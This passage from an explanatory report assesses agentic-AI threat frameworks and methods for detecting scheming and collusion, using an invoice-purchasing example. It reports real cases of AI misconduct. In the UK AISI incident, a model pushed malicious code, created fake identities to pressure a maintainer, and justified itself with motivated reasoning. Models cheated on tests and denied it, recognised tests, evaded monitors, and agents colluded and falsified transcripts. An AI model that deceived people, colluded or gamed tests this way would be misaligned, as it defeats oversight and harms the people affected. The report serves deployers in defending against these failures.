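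Choosing different threats can also change which framework ranks first. Nguyen and colleagues assign 109 of the 193 threats to the operation of a system. On those, the Defense Department toolkit averages 1.651 and OWASP 1.642, a difference of about one point in total across all 109. A company that buys finished agents could reasonably count only these operational threats and so rank the toolkit first.

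The study's OWASP score of 65 percent measures how many agent threats a suite of five documents covers, not the Top 10 alone. The ATLAS score is out of date. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version with 14 tactics and the additions of spring 2025, but MITRE added most of its first techniques for agents in September 2025, so the current version would probably score higher.

In December 2025, Chang and colleagues found gaps in ATLAS's coverage of "agentic system orchestration", the coordination of agents and tools, although Nguyen and colleagues gave it the highest score for two closely related categories. Chang and colleagues were presenting Cisco's competing framework, but the disagreement may also come from different standards, since an average of about 2 means only moderate guidance.

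### How far to trust the figures

The study's results contradict the claim in its abstract that no framework covers more than half of any category. OWASP covers 126 threats in total, but it could cover at most 96 if it covered no more than half of each category.

The category averages confirm the error. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 identity threats, for a total of 41 points. Scoring 1 on every threat would give 19 points. The other 22 must come from threats that reached the pass mark, each of which adds at most two points, so at least 11 of the 19 passed.

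The abstract probably misstates a different finding. In a chart caption, Nguyen and colleagues write that most frameworks don't provide meaningful coverage of any category, because no category's average score across the 16 frameworks reaches 1.6. Even this conclusion doesn't quite follow from the averages. Memory poisoning averages 1.578, which is possible if nearly 58 percent of its scores are 2 and the rest are 1. The abstract's claim could be true if the pass mark were 3, but Nguyen and colleagues don't say that they used that mark.

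The main figures are consistent. OWASP's 67 scores of 1, 98 of 2 and 28 of 3 average 1.798, as published. However, OWASP leads the next two frameworks by only six threats, so a second rater who moved six of its scores below the pass mark would erase the lead. The analysis includes no measure of agreement between raters for its 3,088 scores.

The set of threats has weaknesses too. Nguyen and colleagues produced it with help from generative AI, and according to the abstract, domain experts validated the result. Nguyen and colleagues describe the threats as plausible, not as confirmed vulnerabilities, and the coverage figure counts each equally, however likely or harmful it is. Many of the threats involve the hardware and cloud software that run a model, which the manufacturer doesn't control because it rents the model.

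CIO Influence's *Crew Scaler Releases Landmark Agentic AI Security Study for Multi-Agent Systems*, an announcement of the study, puts the number of risks at "more than 1,000". Crew Scaler is the non-profit that Nguyen runs. That figure may include the entries listed under each of the 193 headings, but the published percentages apply only to the headings. One heading has at least 149 entries and still counts as a single threat.

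Five headings received a score of 1 from every framework:

- exploitation of efficiency targets and resource limits
- data leakage through the planning state of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible sequences of actions
- unpredictable planning with Monte Carlo tree search
- unpredictable planning with hierarchical task networks, which break a task into smaller ones
- "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks"

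These gaps are less alarming than they sound. Three concern specialised planning methods that a simple invoice agent doesn't need, and the last is a catch-all category, which no framework could be expected to address by name. The first matters more to the manufacturer, whose agent might skip a check to save time.

The study was one of the comments on agent security sent to NIST. NIST's own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports much the same agreement as Wallsten and Oh Lam that existing practices need adapting for agents, but that agreement doesn't support any particular percentage.

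### Scheming and collusion among the 193 threats

The study includes both scheming and collusion, but under broader headings. One entry covers agents that behave well only when monitored, and the possibility that several agents learn to evade monitoring together. Another describes agents that keep their performance figures looking normal "while pursuing misaligned objectives". Neither entry requires an attacker, but a third, on agents that learn to act maliciously together, begins with an attacker who has poisoned their training.

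The scores can't show whether a framework deals with these problems. The entry on evading monitors is one of at least 23 under a heading about monitoring agents' decisions, along with entries on incomplete logs and changes to shared rules. A framework might score a 2 for the whole heading with general advice about logging that doesn't help anyone detect an agent that behaves differently when watched.

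*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) lists "Emergent Covert Coordination" as "Not Covered" by the OWASP guide. This threat includes agents developing private codes to get past filters, even if nobody has compromised them. The finding dates from August 2025, four months before OWASP published ASI10, which names collusion but specifies no test for it.

### What the Eticas comparison found

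*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* compares the eight public categories in Eticas's own taxonomy with 18 frameworks. The company's auditors matched them by hand. They count a framework as a strong match for a category if one of its entries exactly or closely matches a subcategory, and as a weak match if its closest entry is only broader, narrower or related. The table gives the counts.

| Eticas category | Strong match | Weak match | No match |
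|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Transparency and explainability | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Reliability | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Governance | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

These counts don't fully support Eticas's conclusion that only frameworks written for agents cover agentic AI. Three of the five strong matches were written for agents: OWASP's agentic list, the AIUC-1 audit standard and the Cloud Security Alliance's profile for agents. But the other two are IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which covers AI in general, and AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks taken from government regulations and company policies. Agentic AI also isn't the least covered category, because environmental impact has fewer strong matches.

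One of the empty cells may also be wrong. Eticas found no match for agentic AI in the MIT AI Risk Repository, but *Who Governs the Machine?* reports that MIT added a subdomain on multi-agent risks in April 2025, before the release of the version Eticas used.

The finding about law is better supported. The EU AI Act has only a weak match for agentic AI, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty has none. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also found gaps for agents in the EU AI Act and in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It adds that no current framework requires logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions across several tool calls. The manufacturer could therefore follow the law and still leave an investigator unable to trace a payment.

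The NIST framework's measured coverage depends heavily on the standard used to judge it. Nguyen and colleagues give it 48.7 percent coverage, while Eticas finds only a weak match for agentic AI. Both can be right because Nguyen and colleagues accept indirect guidance and assess the framework together with NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which Eticas doesn't include.

Eticas's comparison can't reveal a risk that its own taxonomy omits, because that risk would have no row in the table. The auditors therefore also checked their taxonomy against the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. They found that it covered seven directly and four partially, but didn't cover intellectual property. They reported this gap instead of claiming a weak match, which makes the comparison more useful to a buyer.

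Eticas sells AI audits and keeps most of its test methods private, so it benefits if companies conclude that published frameworks are not enough. Still, its worked example shows why listing a risk is different from protecting against it. Seven frameworks have entries that match the leakage of personal data, but that count could not have predicted how often a model would leak it. In published benchmark results, an older model, GPT-4-0314, revealed email addresses in 0 percent of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, 51 percent after one example and 84 percent after three.

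### Measuring the gaps for one system

A developer can measure gaps for a single system in five steps:

1. List the ways the system could cause a loss before opening any published list, then use the lists to add to it.
2. Merge threats that one test would cover, and split those that need different tests. Eticas uses this rule to keep its own categories a consistent size.
3. Define the scores and the pass mark before scoring anything.
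4. Have two people score separately and compare their answers, as with a crosswalk. Record the version of each list.
5. Count at more than one pass mark, and name every threat that fails.

The table applies this to ten threats in the purchasing workflow, using the same 1-to-3 scale. A list gets credit only for guidance aimed at the specific threat. The scores are judgements based on OWASP's agentic list, the July 2026 release of ATLAS and the US agencies' October practices for control incidents.

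| Threat | OWASP | ATLAS | October practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email supplies a wrong account | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A planted note supplies a wrong account weeks later | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| An attacker tampers with an update to the email tool | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| An attacker steals the approving agent's credential | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The purchasing agent guesses an account to meet a deadline | 2 | 1 | 3 |
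| The purchasing agent splits an invoice to avoid human review | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both agents miss the same error because they share a model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| An agent conceals what it is doing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The agents together overpay a supplier by 3 percent | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A supplier bills for goods that never arrived | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Threats scoring 2 or 3** | **8** | **4** | **5** |
| **Threats scoring 3** | **4** | **3** | **1** |

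The October practices rank above ATLAS with a pass mark of 2 but below it with a pass mark of 3. The ranking matters less to the manufacturer than which threats each list covers. ATLAS helps with the four attacks at the top of the table, and the practices help with five failures that can happen without an attacker. Together, the three lists give the manufacturer at least moderate guidance on nine of the ten threats, but specific guidance on only five.

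Splitting a threat can also reverse the ranking. Suppose an employee replaces the first row with three, for hidden text in the body of an email, in a PDF and in a spreadsheet, which brings the total to 12 threats. With a pass mark of 2, ATLAS rises from 40 to 50 percent and the October practices fall from 50 to 42 percent, although neither list has changed. The merging rule in step 2 would have prevented this, because one test with three sample files would cover all three versions.

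The manufacturer should keep a separate count of threats that have a tested, working safeguard. Once the payment system takes account numbers from the vendor database, the company can test that change against the first two threats and the guessed account, which would bring the count to three out of ten. A limit on each invoice would add the split invoice.

The last threat in the table may be the most useful result of the exercise, because none of the three lists deals with it. Neither agent can make the comparison with delivery records, but the payment system could. It could also compare the price with the purchase order, which would catch the 3 percent overpayment whether or not the agents had colluded.

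## Checking for scheming

One of the ten threats in the purchasing workflow was an agent that hides what it is doing. OWASP's list and the October practices both offer moderate guidance on this threat. That guidance is difficult to turn into a check, because an agent that hides its actions will also try to get past the check.

### Scheming and its neighbours

Scheming, as defined at the start, requires both an unintended aim and concealment. An agent that openly refuses to pay a supplier isn't scheming, and neither is one that gets account numbers wrong and hides nothing.

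The same event can have several explanations. Suppose the purchasing agent writes in a proposal that staff have confirmed a new bank account when nobody has.

| Explanation | Why the agent wrote it | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | It misread a saved note about another supplier | Correcting the note ends the problem |
| Reward hacking | The company scores it on invoices paid on time, and the sentence gets proposals approved | The behaviour changes when the score changes |
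| Obedience to an attacker | Hidden text in an email told it to | Removing the email ends the problem |
| Scheming | It has an aim of its own and wants to keep the approving agent from looking | It behaves differently when it expects a check |

Reward hacking and scheming overlap. A high score can be an aim the developer did not intend, so an agent that knowingly cheats for a score and hides the cheating meets the definition of scheming. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports a test of five models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The cheating was reward hacking, and the denials come closer to scheming, but a false account may be just another error, as it may have been with Replit's agent.

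### Why a checklist struggles with it

Most risks on a security list involve something the defender can block, such as a malicious email or a forged message. A scheming agent needs no hostile input, and it uses permissions the company gave it, so each tool call can look normal in the log.

That leaves testing, which is harder for scheming than for most risks. A capability test has to show what a model can do, but as the UK's AI Security Institute points out, a misalignment test has to show whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. If the model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

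A test for scheming can be much less useful if agents recognise it. Suppose 5 percent of agents would cheat their employers, and a test exposes 90 percent of these cheats when they don't recognise it. If none of them recognise it, an agent that passes has about a 0.5 percent chance of being a cheat. If they recognise it 80 percent of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test exposes only 18 percent of them, and an agent that passes has a 4.1 percent chance of being a cheat. Repeating the test won't help much if the agent recognises it by the same feature every time.

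### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

Some of the best public evidence on agents that deceive people when no attacker is involved comes from an accident. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data, in a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

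In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

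Faulty instructions contributed to the behaviour by putting the network needed for the intended solution off limits in some runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. But the institute says the instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

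In the institute's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its progress so that it can continue with a shorter record. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

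With about four or more added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with 16 added facts, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared one. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs (12 percent), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 percent.

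So a company can't check an agent by interviewing it. If the manufacturer asks its purchasing agent whether it would hide a payment, a correct answer shows that the agent knows the rule, but the agent may still break it halfway through a long task. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

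The researchers also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that Mythos 5 used to justify itself, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. A confused model would presumably make some mistakes in the other direction, so Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They think the motive was probably to finish the task, but say that this is difficult to analyse.

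Mythos 5 plainly deceived the maintainer, and Anthropic called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But this falls short of scheming, because the model was trying to solve the exercise the institute had set, and the institute's analysis doesn't show it hiding a different aim from the people running the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise attributes this and earlier incidents to motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and poor operational security.

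The distinction may not be much help to someone monitoring the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions sound justified. A reviewer who relies on an agent's stated reasons can be misled even if the agent never meant to deceive anyone.

Such incidents seem rare, at least in the records Anthropic has searched. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. In those four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration mistake.

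### Better models or better test-takers

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, most of them several times, to see how often the models would attack someone outside the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
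| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Of the two models that scored zero, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, so its figure may be too low.

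In hacking exercises with safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the manufacturer's two agents in the earlier example, tried to deliver malicious code in about a third of its runs. That is worrying, but Astra usually treated the tool results as fake in its reasoning, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. The attacks still broke the limits of its assigned task.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be partly right. The newer models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs.

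Anthropic's later results are inconclusive. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to look for transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice. It found this in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

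The two kinds of suspicion can have opposite effects. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse because it believes nobody can get hurt.

Researchers may not be able to tell whether a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI found that by the end of one capabilities-focused training run, a model's reasoning about its situation had become so elaborate in some scenarios that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test. Evaluation awareness makes scheming harder to rule out, but it isn't itself scheming, because a model can notice a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise.

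Models also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 0.76 percent for simulation awareness when it used a model internally. At that rate, the purchasing agent would treat about three of the manufacturer's 400 monthly invoices as fake. The rate may be different for invoices, but it is a reason not to excuse an agent's bad conduct in a test just because the agent said it knew the test was a simulation.

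### Who the model is trying to please

Developers often can't tell from a model's behavior why it acted that way. A coding model might start using a certain style to score well with the automated grader used in training, or because it predicts that the user prefers that style.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) separates these motives by making them conflict. The researchers train a model further on invented documents to make it believe that the grader rewards one thing and the user or developer wants another. The model's behaviour then shows which of the two it follows. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later versions followed the grader more.

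This is evidence of a motive that could lead to scheming, and it shows that training can strengthen that motive. But this isn't scheming either, because the models weren't necessarily hiding anything, and a preference for the grader's wishes could produce open reward hacking as easily as deception.

The method might also avoid part of the evaluation-awareness problem. The model acquires the belief in earlier training, so the test doesn't have to reveal what it is measuring. A company that rents its model generally can't do the retraining this method requires, but it can ask the developer about the test.

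### Where the lists put scheming

Several existing lists have a category that fits scheming, although people sometimes argue that none does. ATLAS has no such category because it requires an adversary. The table shows what each of the lists that cover scheming provides along with the category.

| Place | Test | Control | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's ASI10 | General advice to red-team, with no pass mark | Monitoring, isolation and a kill switch | Not assigned |
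| NIST's control incident | None; the definition classifies an event afterwards | Ten practices, including containment and shutdown | The organisation operating the agent |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Research categories without thresholds | Possible safeguards, depending on other thresholds | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | An alignment assessment that supports a written argument | Monitoring, sandboxing and code review | Anthropic |

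Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most developed entry. It breaks its argument into a series of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. An outsider can therefore see which claim a new finding would weaken. But the argument is about catastrophic harm, mostly from Anthropic's own use of its models, so a deployer can't use it to show that an agent won't cheat on invoices.

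NIST's definition has a different advantage in that it requires neither concealment nor proof of a motive. The safeguard that an agent compromises can also be implicit, so the UK incident would probably qualify even though the institute hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people. But the definition would miss a scheming agent that broke no policy. For example, if the purchasing agent quietly favoured one repair firm over equally good competitors, and the manufacturer had no rule about choosing suppliers, the agent might not compromise any safeguard.

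Specific tests for scheming exist outside the lists. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records a December 2024 study in which several of six leading models could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. The study did not show that they tend to do so. In July 2026, Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. UK AISI has two tests for sabotage of AI safety research. One measures whether a model sabotages its work unprompted. The other gives the model a record in which sabotage has already begun and measures whether the model continues it.

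Scheming appears in several places in the risk taxonomies, but none of these entries comes with a test that a deployer's agent could pass or fail.

### Whether containment makes the motive irrelevant

A good reply is that a deployer doesn't need to know whether an agent is scheming. A permission limit stops a payment whether the agent wants to steal the money, has misread an email or is obeying a criminal. Security teams already know how to set such limits and keep logs.

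The UK institute drew much the same lesson, concluding in its incident report that good containment should not rely on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) repeats the point even though its subject is the model's alignment. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned tests before resuming most of its work.

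In the purchasing workflow, the reply holds for any harm a fixed rule can describe. The account lookup prevents misdirected payments and the daily limit caps losses at $50,000, whatever the agents are trying to do.

It fails where the agent needs discretion to do its job. The right price for a repair, for example, depends on the hours worked and parts used, so the agent can't look it up in a database. An agent that approved inflated repair bills from a genuine supplier would stay within every limit. Tighter permissions could prevent this only by requiring a person to judge the bills, which would take that part of the job away from the agent.

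Logging fails in a related way because the agent writes the reasons that appear in the log. The log will accurately show that the agent approved a bill, but the agent may have falsified its reason for doing so. After a hijacking, an investigator can look for the email that started it, but a scheming agent leaves no such trigger to find.

Hijacked and scheming agents also need different fixes. If a malicious email hijacked an agent, the developer can delete the email, clear the agent's notes and restart it. Those steps won't remove a tendency to scheme that comes from the model, because the restarted agent still runs on that model.

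Containment limits what an agent can do, while control means that the agent reliably does what people direct. The difference matters when a company relaxes its limits. Suppose the agents have a clean record for six months and the finance director wants to raise the approval limit from $10,000 to $25,000. If the record is clean only because the payment system blocked every bad proposal, it is evidence that the payment system works, not that the agents are reliable. The director should check how many proposals the system blocked, and why, before raising the limit.

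Containment can also have unnoticed gaps. In the UK incident, the institute's security staff spotted unusual traffic during general monitoring, and the maintainer caught the malicious code by reading it. The institute admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which is a weak safeguard against a more capable agent.

### What a deployer can check today

The manufacturer can start by asking OpenAI whether anyone has tested this version of the model for deception and sabotage, and whether the tester was independent. It can also ask how often the model recognised that it was being tested, and whether it behaved differently when it did. A supplier that can't answer this hasn't shown that a good test result applies to real work. The manufacturer can also ask whether OpenAI's monitoring compares the model's reasoning with its actions or relies mainly on the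 reasoning.

Next, the manufacturer can adapt the backlog test from the discussion of ATLAS. It can run the test in a copy of the system that can't send money and add a score for invoices paid on time. Old invoices in their original format will look less like a test than invented ones. The agent should also start from notes that record several failed attempts, because problems appeared in the middle of long tasks in the UK tests.

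The tester should record both what the agent proposes and what it says about the proposal. If the agent guesses an account and labels it unverified, it has broken a rule openly, but if it writes that staff have confirmed the account, it has made a false statement that could mislead the approving agent. The tester can then remove the score and rerun the test. If the false statements stop, reward hacking is a more likely explanation than scheming.

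The UK institute's continuation test also adapts well. The tester could plant a note in which an earlier step had already hidden a mismatch from the approving agent. The purchasing agent would pass only if it reported this, rather than ignoring it or adding to the deception.

The number of runs limits what any of these tests can show. If an agent makes no false statement in 25 runs, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident only that its rate of false statements is below about 11 percent under those conditions. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a false statement. Even a 1 percent rate would mean false statements on about four of 400 monthly invoices.

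When no rule can check a decision, inspecting real work at random is better than staging a test, because the agent has no test to recognise. Suppose the company receives 40 repair bills a month, the agent approves four inflated ones, and an employee who can spot them inspects eight bills at random. The chance of catching at least one is about 61 percent in a month and 94 percent over three months. The employee should choose the bills after payment and keep the choice out of any record the agents can read. If the company always inspected the first eight bills of the month, an agent that noticed this could inflate only the later ones.

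If a test or an inspection finds a false statement, the manufacturer should keep the full record and send it to OpenAI before rewriting the agent's instructions. New wording might stop the statement from appearing in that test without changing what the agent does elsewhere.

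## Checking for collusion between agents

The manufacturer relies on its approving agent to catch the purchasing agent's bad proposals. That check would fail if the two agents colluded, meaning they coordinated against the interests of those they work for. It would also fail if both agents made the same mistakes without coordinating.

### Three reasons for one bad approval

Suppose a repair firm bills the manufacturer $8,900 for a job worth $6,000. The purchasing agent proposes paying the full amount, and the approving agent approves it.

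An attacker may have coordinated the agents. Hidden text in the invoice could lead the purchasing agent to write that staff had agreed to the price, and the approving agent might accept this claim.

Incentives could produce the same result without a secret message or even an agreement between the agents. If the company scores both agents on invoices paid on time, the purchasing agent scores better by leaving out its doubts, and the approving agent scores better by asking no questions.

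The agents run on the same model, so they may also make the same error, such as misreading the labour charges on this type of invoice. This is not collusion, because nothing has coordinated them.

Of the three cases, only the attack is an ordinary security threat, but the log could look much the same in all of them. Each agent used its own credential, and the message between them carried a valid signature. The amount was below $10,000, and the money went to the account in the vendor database. The manufacturer overpaid by $2,900 even though every safeguard worked as designed.

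Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, separate what goes wrong between agents from what causes it. They list three failure modes:

- miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate
- conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate
- collusion, when agents cooperate although people don't want them to

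They also list seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has), and multi-agent security. This classification puts correlated failures among similar agents under network effects, which separates shared errors from collusion. It also allows for collusion without intent.

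One example of incentives at work is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competing stations. The evidence is indirect because nobody observed an agreement, and the algorithms were much simpler than language models. But it suggests that software can learn to keep prices high even when no attacker is involved.

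### What a shared model does to the error rate

Suppose the purchasing agent gets 5 percent of the 360 small invoices wrong, which makes 18 bad proposals a month. The approving agent works out each payment for itself, also with a 5 percent error rate, and returns any proposal that differs from its own answer. A bad payment then goes out only if the approving agent errs on the same invoice and reaches the same wrong answer. The expected number per month is

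18 × [q + ρ(1 − q)] × s.

Here q is the error rate of 5 percent, and ρ is the correlation between the two agents' errors, from 0 if they err independently to 1 if they always err together. The last term, s, is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the approving agent errs on a bad proposal | Bad payments per month if s = 1/3 | Bad payments per month if s = 0.6 |
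|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 6.0 | 10.8 |

If errors were independent and s were one third, the manufacturer would make fewer than four bad payments a year. If errors had a correlation of 0.5 and s were 0.6, it would make about 68, or 19 times as many, even though neither agent had become less accurate.

The two values of s come from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, pairs of models agreed on 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The study did not measure errors on invoices, and the values of ρ in the table are assumptions.

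Two copies of one model would probably do worse than the average pair. Two closely related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. If s and ρ were both 1, the approving agent would let all 18 bad proposals through.

Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs in this dataset, and 7 points more often in a larger one. More accurate models also made more similar errors. One pair from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

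A different type of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of AI judge, and found correlated errors that persisted in the vendors' higher-tier products. It tested only two decision models, so the result may not hold for others.

The manufacturer also can't rely on disagreement between the agents as a warning. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently share an error, there is no contradiction to detect. A dashboard that counts disputes between the two agents would look best if they had exactly the same blind spots.

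### Coordination without an attacker

The best-documented real case of collusion between agents is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Some ran experiments that would help the group even though they risked failing their own tasks, so individual self-interest doesn't fully explain the coordination.

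The agents also falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, although each change METR saw was small. A company that checks its logs for collusion should therefore keep them where no agent can edit them.

Fortune (2026) reports another case, in which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a largely dormant German programming wiki for about two months.

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) built a small version of that wiki to find out how such coordination grows. Copies of a model took a four-question quiz, and each copy's private notes contained two of the answers. The instructions prohibited sharing answers and didn't mention that the other participants were copies. All the copies could write on the wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could find another's answer only by guessing the exact page title. A title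 that the copies chose independently because it seemed obvious would be what economists call a Schelling point.

The collusion rate was the share of missing answers that a copy got right after reading them on another copy's page. Averaged over five models, it rose from 17 percent with two copies to 39 percent with 16 and 56 percent with 128. With 128 copies, the rates for individual models ranged from 13 to 93 percent.

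In a comparison of 14 models with 16 copies each, the rule against sharing reduced collusion in eight models, but two of the models still colluded in 73 and 62 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded 55 percent of the time without the rule and never with it. A written prohibition is therefore worth including, but a company has to test whether its own model obeys it.

Mixing models reduced collusion somewhat. When Tan and colleagues combined two copies each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, the group colluded 15 percentage points less than the average of the two single-model groups. The models tended to choose different page titles, so they rarely found each other's answers. This is a better argument for using two models than the evidence on shared errors, but it applies only to agents that have to find each other, and the manufacturer's agents already have a channel.

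The copies also imitated what they saw. In one test, Tan and colleagues gave pairs of Gemma copies a page that a group of 64 had filled with answers, and the share that posted their own answers rose from 20 to 63 percent. If the approving agent can see a long record of approvals made without questions, it might also approve without asking any, though nobody has tested this with payments.

### Comparing what agents say with what they do

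In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared task, such as transferring patients between hospital departments or dividing up software jobs. They then opened a private channel between two of the agents without telling them to misuse it.

They measured the pair's advantage, meaning how much closer the two came to their own best outcomes than the other agents did to theirs. They also had a language model read the messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5.

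| Measure | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to benefit the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pairs gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude unprompted, but the gains they found in 11 of 19 models are weak support for this. They counted any gain above zero. If the private channel made no difference and gains and losses were equally likely, 11 or more models would show a gain about a third of the time. The channel also gives two agents more room to plan, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this benefit from the effect of secrecy.

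Their more useful finding is that the collusion scores were only weakly related to the advantage that pairs gained. Some agents planned to collude and then didn't, while others gained an advantage through messages that looked innocent. The manufacturer would therefore learn little about overpayments by having a third AI read the messages between its two agents. It would learn more from the comparison with purchase orders and delivery records.

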